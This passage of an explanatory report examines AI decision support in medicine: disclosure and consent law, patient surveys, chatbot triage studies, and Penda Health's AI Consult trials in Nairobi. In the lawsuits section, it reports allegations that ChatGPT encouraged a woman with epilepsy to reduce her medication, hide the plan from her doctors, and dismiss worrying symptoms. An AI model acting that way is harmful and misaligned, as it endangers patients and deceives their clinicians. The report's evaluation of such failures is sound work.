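One reply to her is that IBM chose to use a fixed ranking, and AI doesn't require one. A language model can ask Mr Hollis what he fears most and compare the options with that in mind. It can also give advice without making the decision, as a consultant does when she writes to a family doctor. And it should be compared with real doctors, who often guess wrong about what their patients want. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors thought 71% of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but 7% of the patients did.

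The comparison with real doctors is the strongest part of this reply, and it leaves no reason to think that patients' values are safe when doctors decide without computers. But a model that can elicit preferences won't necessarily do so, and a language model's weighting is harder to see than Watson's, which at least ranked by a stated measure. A doctor who undervalues independence affects her own patients, some of whom will see a colleague next time, whereas a widely used model with the same bias would bring it to every clinic that uses it.

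Mr Hollis's doctor can avoid most of the problem by first asking him what he wants and putting his answer in the prompt: "He would accept a fair risk of bleeding to avoid a stroke that put him in a nursing home." She can then ask the model what it would advise for a man with the opposite view. If the advice is identical, the model has probably ignored his preference, or the decision doesn't depend on it.

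### Whether to tell him about the model

She also has to decide whether to tell him that she used a model. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about any use of AI in their care. When Pew asked about particular tasks, 81% wanted to know if AI helped make a diagnosis, 72% if it took notes during the appointment, and 56% if it only scheduled the visit.

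Respect for those wishes is one reason to tell patients that AI was used. Another is that patients who hear what the software assumed can correct it. If she says, "The program used an age of 80 and suggested the lower dose," Mr Hollis can tell her that the age is wrong. A patient who learns about the AI later may also wonder what else his clinician kept from him.

The main argument against disclosing the use of AI is that doctors don't usually disclose their other sources. A doctor who looks up a dose in a reference book or phones a cardiologist doesn't usually tell the patient, and she takes responsibility for the advice either way. Patients could also soon stop reading the notice closely if every letter and lab report carries it. Worse, a doctor who says "the AI recommends this" may lead her patient to trust the advice more than she does, or to think that she is no longer responsible for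 it.

Fear of losing patients' trust is a weak reason for doctors not to disclose that they used AI, because trust that depends on the patient not knowing something has little value. However, a patient who hears only "I used AI" hasn't learned whether the tool is any good or whether anybody checked it, so a drop in trust may not reflect better understanding.

Using AI is like consulting a reference book when a clinician looks up a single fact. The comparison is less convincing when she enters a man's whole history and gets back a plan, since most patients would not expect that and some would worry about where the history went. She could tell him: "I ran your case through an AI tool without your name. It suggested half the usual dose, but it had your age wrong, so I checked the label and you need the full dose." In about ten seconds, she can explain what the tool did, what she did and why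 he can rely on the result.

### Consent and the disclosure laws

For informed consent to a treatment, the doctor has to explain what it involves, its important risks and benefits, and the reasonable alternatives. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a risk counts as important if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant. Many US states apply a similar test, while others look to what doctors customarily tell patients.

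Neither test clearly requires a doctor to tell the patient that she consulted a model. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law professor Glenn Cohen found that existing US doctrine gave only weak support to a duty to disclose. The doctrine concerns the risks of the treatment and its alternatives, so the 72% in Pew's survey would not establish a duty even if it showed that a reasonable patient attaches significance to AI. If Mr Hollis's doctor has checked the dose, apixaban carries the same risks for him whether or not a model suggested it first. The argument for disclosure gets stronger as she checks less, because the chance that the software is wrong then becomes part of the risk he is taking.

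Lawmakers have therefore written separate rules. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, requires a clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer saying so and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of an email and stay on screen throughout an online chat, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024). The rule doesn't apply to messages about scheduling or billing, and the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break it, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024).

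The law also makes an exception for any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. If software writes to Mr Hollis about his new creatinine result and sends the message automatically, it must include the disclaimer. The same message wouldn't need one if his doctor had reviewed the draft before sending it. This gives clinics a good reason to have a provider read the drafts, but a tired doctor who glances at forty of them in a morning may satisfy the exception without catching many errors.

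California's rule covers messages, so it wouldn't require his doctor to mention the model when she speaks to him herself. Texas law goes further, and since September 2025 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on treatment based on a patient's record, to tell their patients. More rules are likely to follow. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites an AI-policy advocacy group's count of 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed in 2026, with disclosure among the most common subjects.

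### How people judge doctors who use AI

Moritz Reis and colleagues at the University of Würzburg tested whether mentioning AI changes what people think of a doctor. According to HealthDay's *Survey Reveals Public Has Negative Perceptions of Physicians Using AI* (2025), they showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors, which differed in whether they mentioned AI and in what the doctor used it for. Participants rated the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and their own willingness to make an appointment.

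Doctors who used AI scored lower on all four, whether they used it for diagnosis, treatment or paperwork. The drops were small, but the researchers are concerned, according to the University of Würzburg, that small losses of trust could add up as AI spreads. They advise doctors who mention AI to address patients' worries and explain the benefits, such as less paperwork leaving more time for the patient.

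It is odd that using AI for paperwork made any difference, since it has no obvious bearing on whether a doctor is competent. People may have been reacting to the word "AI", or to a doctor choosing to advertise it. They had only one line of text to go on and no history with the doctor, whereas Mr Hollis has known his doctor for years and can ask her what she means.

Disclosure had a similarly small effect on written replies to patients. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier and colleagues, 2025), members of a Duke University patient panel rated replies to hypothetical messages. Panel members were slightly more satisfied with AI-drafted replies than with clinicians' replies, but slightly less satisfied if a note said that AI was the author.

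Doctors may overestimate how much patients object to AI making decisions about their care. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports two polls by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America. Of 5,330 US adults, 56% would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment as long as their doctor could change or override them, and 9% would be comfortable if no doctor reviewed the decisions. In the other poll, 36% of 1,007 clinicians thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override.

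Thompson calls this a 20-point gap, but it compares two different things, the share of patients who were comfortable and the share of clinicians who expected a majority to be. If every clinician had guessed that 45% of patients would be comfortable, none would have expected a majority. The gap would then have been 56 points, even though each guess was only 11 points too low. The polls suggest that clinicians underestimate their patients' comfort, but they don't show by how much.

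A June 2026 Pew survey, covered in CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, asked a different question and got nearly the opposite result. It found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with doctors using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Gallup's question gave AI a larger role, with the AI deciding and the doctor only able to override it, yet more people were comfortable with it. The most likely reason is that Gallup mentioned the override. Gallup's other figures fit this explanation. For medication decisions, 49% were comfortable if AI decided and a doctor could override it, 45% if a doctor decided with some help from AI, and 11% if no doctor took part. People seem to care much more about whether a doctor is involved than about whether the doctor or the AI decides first.

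### What people do

All these figures come from asking people about hypothetical care, and people's behaviour looks rather different. In a poll by the survey firm SSRS for Ohio State University's medical centre, the share of Americans open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026. But over roughly the same period, the share who use AI to look for health information rose from 17% to 29%, according to KFF figures in TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026).

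Patients can hold these attitudes and still use AI. Someone can ask a chatbot about a rash when the surgery is shut and still want a doctor to look at it in the morning. But a doctor who knew only about the attitudes would expect her patients to avoid AI, when many have already consulted it about the problem they bring to her.

Most people who use AI for health advice still see doctors. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that one in four US adults have used AI for health information or advice, and that more than half of recent users did so before or after seeing a doctor. But Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that one in seven had avoided a visit after using AI, and TechTarget cites an August survey of 1,250 insured adults in which 15% had acted on medical advice from AI without first consulting a doctor.

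Chatbots usually tell patients to consult a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of models' mental health advice, varied who seemed to be asking and what they wanted. When the questioner appeared to be a patient asking about medication, 99.6% of answers recommended consulting a professional, compared with 57.7% for a clinician with the same kind of question. Yet in a KFF survey from March 2026, also reported in TechTarget's article, 42% of people who used AI to learn about their health did not follow up with a professional. Recommending a consultation clearly doesn't ensure that one happens, although the survey covered all kinds of health questions, many of which probably needed no appointment.

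Patients also don't know much about how their doctors use AI. In the Gallup poll, 89% of clinicians had used AI for work in the past year. In Pew's survey, only 16% of adults said that a provider had ever used it in their care, while 46% weren't sure. Much of the clinicians' use may not have involved a particular patient, so the figures needn't match, but a gap that wide suggests that doctors often don't mention using AI.

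Even the behaviour reported in these surveys is limited to what people remember and are willing to admit. Participants in the advertisement study didn't have to find another doctor, and nobody in the polls turned down a prescription. A better test would have doctors tell a random half of their patients about the AI, then compare how many in each half came back and how many took their pills.

### What happens when the public consults a model

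Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, observed people using chatbots. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios of someone falling ill at home. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally turn to, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

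Sivanathan and colleagues cite this study, in which people using a model identified a relevant condition far less often than the models did alone. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Fewer than 34.5% | Fewer than 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and those without a model had 76% higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

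The transcripts show that information was lost both when people described the illness and when they interpreted the reply. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, largely because people hadn't described the illness fully. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person added more later in just seven of those. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of which were correct, and the conditions people listed at the end were only slightly more accurate than that.

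Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants described the signs of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

All three models in the study are now old, and none of the participants had a real headache. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms better than a participant reading from a sheet, or might panic and describe them worse. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people would do better with them. Simulating patients with AI isn't a reliable way to find out, because the simulated patients in the study did better than the human participants and made different mistakes.

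Later products can still give wrong advice, even when the user understands it correctly. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how soon to see a clinician. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which the product rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 64.8% of problems suitable for home care as more urgent. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which reports that test, points out that underrating an emergency can delay life-saving treatment, and that the error may reach patients without a clinician seeing it first. The test used written cases, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

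Chatbots may be more useful for helping patients prepare questions for their doctor than for answering those questions. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of Google's health app to a plain chatbot or to one that followed a set plan. The second chatbot asked about their symptoms and history, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the chatbot with the set plan felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one.

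This kind of tool avoids part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found, because the software prompts patients for the facts and a clinician makes the decision. But the researchers all worked for Google, and nobody prepared without AI, so the study can't show that patients prepare better with a chatbot than with pencil and paper. Only 460 of the 866 conversations led to a survey response. When clinicians rated a sample of the conversations, their ratings had little relation to patients' satisfaction, so a patient can evidently feel well prepared after a conversation that a doctor would rate poorly.

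### When a patient brings a chatbot's advice

Some patients act on AI advice before asking a clinician. On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death in February. In *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*, Sen reports their allegations that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide the plan from her doctors, and that it dismissed worrying symptoms. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, said the case involved an older version, and argued that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. In a lawsuit from July, Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care before he had a life-threatening clot in his lungs. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional medical care.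 No court has ruled on whether the claims in either lawsuit are true.

Clinicians can ask patients whether they have changed anything on a chatbot's advice without waiting for a ruling. How they ask probably matters. "A lot of people look these things up first. Did you?" is easier to answer truthfully than "You haven't been asking ChatGPT, have you?" TechTarget cites figures from Zocdoc, a company that sells appointment booking, in which 39% of patients feared that their doctor would judge them for using AI, while 77% of doctors felt positive about patients using it. Many patients may therefore be hiding something that their doctor wouldn't mind.

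Suppose Mr Hollis says yes and takes out his phone. The answer on the screen warns that blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding in older people who fall, and advises him to talk to his doctor. The answer has no mistakes in it, so instead of replying that chatbots make mistakes, his doctor asks to see what he typed. He had written, "I'm 79 and I had a fall. Are blood thinners dangerous?"

He left out his heart rhythm, so the answer didn't mention strokes. He also asked a yes-or-no question about danger, much as some participants did in the study by Bean and colleagues. She tells him the warning is fair but covers only half of his problem. Then she shows him the table with both halves and asks which column he would rather be in. He looks at it for a while and picks the one with fewer strokes.

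She asks whether the chatbot suggested anything else. It had mentioned turmeric capsules for his hip, and he has been taking them since Sunday. They aren't on his medication list and may make bleeding more likely, so she asks him to stop them along with the ibuprofen before he starts apixaban.

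## Supervising decision support in a working clinic

Mr Hollis's doctor can check one answer about one patient, but whoever runs a clinic has to know whether the software helps across thousands of visits and dozens of clinicians. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but has three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree.

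### Two versions of AI Consult

Penda built fixed rules into its electronic record in 2019 and 2020. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that adherence to guidelines then rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, although Penda was also trying to improve quality in other ways. The rules covered only some common conditions, so in February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

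In the first version, the officer pressed a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes four prompts the officer could choose from, including one for a full consultation that gave several paragraphs of feedback. The officer could follow the advice, ignore it, or never press the button.

The second version, from January 2025, needs no button. Whenever the officer leaves an important field in the record, such as diagnosis or medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour:

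- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a serious concern and opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.

An officer who acknowledges a red alert can still leave the plan as it was.

Penda put much of the work into adjusting when the check ran and what triggered an alert. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and didn't want to take it back. Early on, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red for problems such as missing vital signs. It added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

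### Harmful advice in the first version

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, recruited 30 Kenyan doctors to review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, all from visits where the officer had asked the first version of the system for a full consultation. The reviewers judged that the advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of cases, but they found invented or inaccurate content in 50 replies. One reply interpreted "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

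They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies (7.8%) and considered 37 of them a major concern. Officers adopted this advice in 67 cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

However, AI Consult helped remove a risk already in the officer's notes in 67 cases (coincidentally the same number) and reduce one in another 51. The success rate depends on how many notes contained a risk, but the reviewers' answers to two questions give different totals.

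| Records counted as having a risk at the start | Risk removed | Risk removed or reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 547, where reviewers identified a safety concern | 12.2% | 21.6% |
| 666, where reviewers later gave an answer other than "no risk" | 10.1% | 17.7% |

The 22% and the 58% of harmful recommendations that officers adopted (67 of 115) measure different things. Agweyu and colleagues nevertheless compare them, and conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice. The 22% includes only instances where the model identified the risk and the officer changed the plan, whereas harmful advice could count as adopted even when the officer changed nothing. A later audit of the 37 major cases found that most involved omissions, such as a reply that endorsed a wrong treatment the officer had already written down.

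Officers made no changes in response to the model in 62% of visits. If they usually left their notes alone, they would appear to adopt most of the bad advice that matched their notes and miss most of the good advice that didn't, even if they trusted bad advice no more than good. This probably explains part of the gap, though the audit didn't cover the 78 minor cases. Officers kept a risky plan in 362 visits despite helpful advice, so for this version, advice that officers didn't read or didn't follow was a bigger problem than harmful advice.

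### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

The second version let Penda measure unheeded advice. A visit is "left in red" if the model's last response on any part of the notes was red. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, logging the alerts it would have shown without displaying them.

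In the first weeks, officers left 35% to 40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda made the software faster. From March it also coached officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to help the others, and showed officers how often they left visits in red compared with their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with alerts and stayed at 40% among those without.

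Korom and colleagues then had 108 physicians rate 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits from the notes alone, without knowing which officers had AI Consult. After the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, before the coaching, they made 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better software may explain some of the improvement, but errors seem to have fallen much less when officers had the same model but little encouragement to use it.

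OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and helped to write the report, so the report's favourable conclusions need independent support. The raters agreed with one another only moderately better than chance about whether a note contained an error, though their ratings broadly matched the colours.

| Final colour | Notes with a diagnostic error | Notes with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
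| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The raters found an error in a third of the treatment plans with a green tick. For the choice of tests, the colour made no difference. A manager who reviewed only the red visits would therefore miss many errors.

### The randomised trial

None of this establishes that patients did better. In Penda's routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had AI Consult weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The calls reached fewer than 40% of patients.

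Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a larger test of outcomes from April to July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version and enrolled 9,691 patients. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that all of an officer's patients were in the same group as the officer. Research assistants who didn't know the group assignments phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

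Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But the adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two groups, was 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08. A value below 1 favours the AI. Neither the raw nor the adjusted difference is clear enough to rule out chance.

### How the two figures can point in opposite directions

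For example, this could happen if one clinic had sicker patients than another and the software cut failures by a quarter in both.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

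The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often with or without AI. An adjusted analysis compares patients within the same clinic, which removes this distortion.

Something similar probably happened in the trial. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The earlier Penda study had split the officers evenly within each clinic, but the trial evidently didn't achieve this. The main analysis allowed for differences between clinics and between officers, so one busy officer with unusual patients couldn't dominate the result either.

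The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A manager can reasonably conclude that AI Consult doesn't transform short-term outcomes, but not that it has no effect or causes no rare harms. Only 31 of the analysed patients died or went into hospital, 14 with AI and 17 without. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

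### Why better notes may not change the next two weeks

Among 2,000 visits that the expert panel reviewed, notes by officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Better notes might not affect treatment failure, for several reasons.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer writes. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of control patients in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues. Even if every failure came from such an error, preventing 13% of the errors would prevent 13% of the failures, or about 2.6 per 1,000 patients. The researchers designed that trial to detect a larger fall, of 10 per 1,000.

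Some benefits may also come too late for a phone call on day 14 to detect. An officer who finds high blood pressure today may prevent a stroke in ten years. Some good decisions also disappoint patients in the short term. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the officer had given them an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than when all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). A clinic that judged officers by how many patients sought care elsewhere would reward them for prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

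More worryingly, the notes may improve without the care improving. The trial offers some support for this, since officers with AI Consult had better-rated treatment plans but were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with fever. That subgroup had only 315 patients, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the possibility more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients, wrote a plan, got comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the language model was OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024.

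The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary medicines but included more useless tests.

Academic doctors who saw only the paperwork for 59 patients found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of about 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement was about the long-term value of treating high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have been right about that. The 59 patients also weren't typical, and the study is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. But it gives good reason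 to distrust any supervision that consists only of reading notes, because a note can become more complete and consistent while still missing what was wrong with the patient.

The health workers were also poor at judging which of the model's recommendations to follow. They followed about a third, and were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The trials of automation bias found that clinicians often accept wrong advice, but these health workers chose poorly even though they rejected most of the advice.

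### A thousand red alerts

In the Nairobi trial, the expert panel also reviewed 1,000 replies that had triggered red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of the officers' responses justified.

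Most of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed at least part of the advice, so the 72% figure is not the rate at which officers wrongly rejected good advice. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, 484 other responses were unjustified too. Unsafe advice can't explain many of those, because only 42 replies were unsafe. In hundreds of cases, the panel must have faulted how officers followed advice that it considered acceptable. Most likely, it counted following only part of the advice as unjustified unless the record gave a reason.

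The article doesn't define "justified" or explain how the researchers chose the 1,000 alerts, so this is a guess. The panel also worked from records. One Penda officer complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. An officer who had such a reason but didn't write it down would look careless to a reviewer.

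The 4.2% covers only red alerts, so it can't be compared directly with the 7.8% from the first version, where reviewers looked at all kinds of advice. It also leaves out cases where the software should have raised an alert and didn't. And advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. For example, a suggestion to record one more detail of the history may be sensible, but ignoring it may not harm anyone.

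Even so, 92% is high, and the panel had no obvious reason to favour the software. Officers who left a red alert unresolved were probably wrong more often than right. A clinic should therefore want officers to follow more of these alerts, and should ask for a short reason when they don't follow one.

### When a physician reviews the AI's plan

AI Consult comments on the work of a clinician who has seen the patient. Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested the reverse, with a physician reviewing the AI's work, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Their guardrailed version of AMIE interviews the patient by text chat but may not give individual medical advice. It writes up the history and drafts a diagnosis and plan, which a primary care physician edits or approves before the patient sees them.

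The study used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. The system's histories and draft plans were rated higher than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who also had to take histories without giving advice. The comparison probably understates the clinicians' ability, because they weren't used to working that way. Supervising the system also took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in Google's earlier research.

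In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues call this the closest comparison to AI Consult, but it gives the supervisor a harder job. A Penda officer who gets bad advice has the patient in the room and can ask another question. A physician who reviews an AI's plan depends on the history the AI took, which may lack something the patient never mentioned. The results from Kano suggest that a well-written page can easily impress reviewers even if the history is incomplete.

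A clinic that uses this design could have the physician speak briefly to each patient, or to a random sample of them, before approving the plan. That would use some of the time saved, but it is the only part of the review in which the physician can find facts the AI missed.

### The time it takes

In the earlier Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. For an officer who sees 25 patients a day, the difference adds up to about 85 minutes. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

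The coaching may explain why the results differ. In the first study, Penda pushed officers to write fuller notes and resolve their red alerts, and visits with more alerts took longest. In the trial, officers got no extra encouragement. If coaching does explain the difference, the extra minutes went partly to acting on the advice, and a clinic that wants the improvement should plan for that time. A manager who is told only that the software doesn't slow anyone down should check whether staff are reading the alerts.

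The model itself is cheap by comparison. In the trial, it cost about 4 US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. Those figures don't include the cost of the engineers, the coaches or the doctors who review records.

### Loss of skill

Agweyu and colleagues share the German trainees' worry that relying on AI could weaken clinicians' own skills. They cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it for some procedures and not for others.

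| | Procedures | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is large for a few months, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused it. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer growths to find.

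The last row of the table shows that doctors using the software found fewer adenomas than they had without it a few months earlier. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The doctors may also have lost skill, with the software making up for only part of the loss. The study is a reason to watch for deskilling, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall the software caused.

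Penda's early figures suggest the opposite. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits that "started red", meaning that the model's first response on some part of the notes was red. That share fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those in shadow mode. The officers seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them, but they may instead have learned to write notes that don't trigger a red response. Nobody removed the alerts to check whether the improvement lasted.

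The difference in design may matter. Colonoscopy software marks the growth while the doctor is still looking, so it can replace some of her searching. AI Consult responds after the officer, who still has to think first, has written something down. But 11 weeks is short, and an officer who expects the software to catch mistakes could still become careless after a year.

### What to measure each month

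A clinic could build a monthly check out of what Penda and its researchers counted. Each measure can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with the clinician's reason | Alerts that nobody sees, reads or believes | Clinicians can reword a note to clear the alert |
| Harmful advice in a random sample of records, and how much of it reached the plan | Whether clinicians catch bad advice | A small sample misses rare harms |
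| Good advice that clinicians ignored, from the same sample | Help that patients didn't get | The reviewer sees only the notes |
| Visits that start red | Whether first drafts are getting better or worse | It changes when the model or its instructions change |
| Length of visits and number of alerts | Overload, or alerts dismissed unread | Sicker patients take longer |
| Follow-up calls, hospital admissions and safety reports | Serious trouble | There are too few events to show small changes |

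The left-in-red rate is useful mainly because Penda could act on it. It is also the easiest measure to game, especially if managers rank clinicians by it. Korom and colleagues had language models rate the notes as well as physicians. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% drop in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings, perhaps because officers had learned to satisfy a similar model. A physician should therefore read some of the notes, including green ones, and also ask a few of the patients.

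Safety reports can't replace this reading, because somebody has to notice a problem before reporting it. Penda staff filed 12 reports during the earlier study, and AI Consult's advice hadn't caused the harm in any of them. But reviewers of the first version found potentially harmful advice in about one reply in 13, though none of that advice had led to known harm. The reports were more useful for showing where alerts had failed to reach anyone. In one case, early in the rollout when officers couldn't reliably see alerts, a baby with low oxygen died after the software had produced several red ones.

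A small sample of records can easily miss major safety problems. If 2.5% of replies contain one, as in the first version, a reviewer who reads 30 random records has a 47% chance of finding none. With 100 records, the chance falls to about 8%. Reviewing 100 records a month at five minutes each takes more than eight hours, and the clinic should include that staff time in the cost of the software.

Measuring outcomes requires even more visits. A clinic with 1,000 visits a month and a failure rate of 2% would expect 20 failures a month, but in most months chance alone would put the count anywhere from about 11 to 29. A real improvement from 20 to 15 would be indistinguishable from chance, though the clinic would notice a jump to 40.

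The clinic should also record which model and instructions were in use, start a new count whenever either changes, and decide in advance what would make it act. If the usual number of major problems is two or three per 100 records and a reviewer finds seven, the chance of getting a count that high through bad luck alone is roughly 1 in 70. The manager could then switch off that type of advice until somebody has read the seven records and found out what they have in common.

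## Meeting the legal rules on human review

A clinic that reads 100 of its records a month mostly does so by choice. United States and European laws on human review of AI advice mainly regulate the companies that make the software. These companies usually have to make review possible, but hardly any rule requires Mr Hollis's doctor to carry it out.

### The four conditions in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, has long treated some decision support as a medical device, and a company may need the agency's permission before it sells one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets all four of these conditions:

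1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a test or monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

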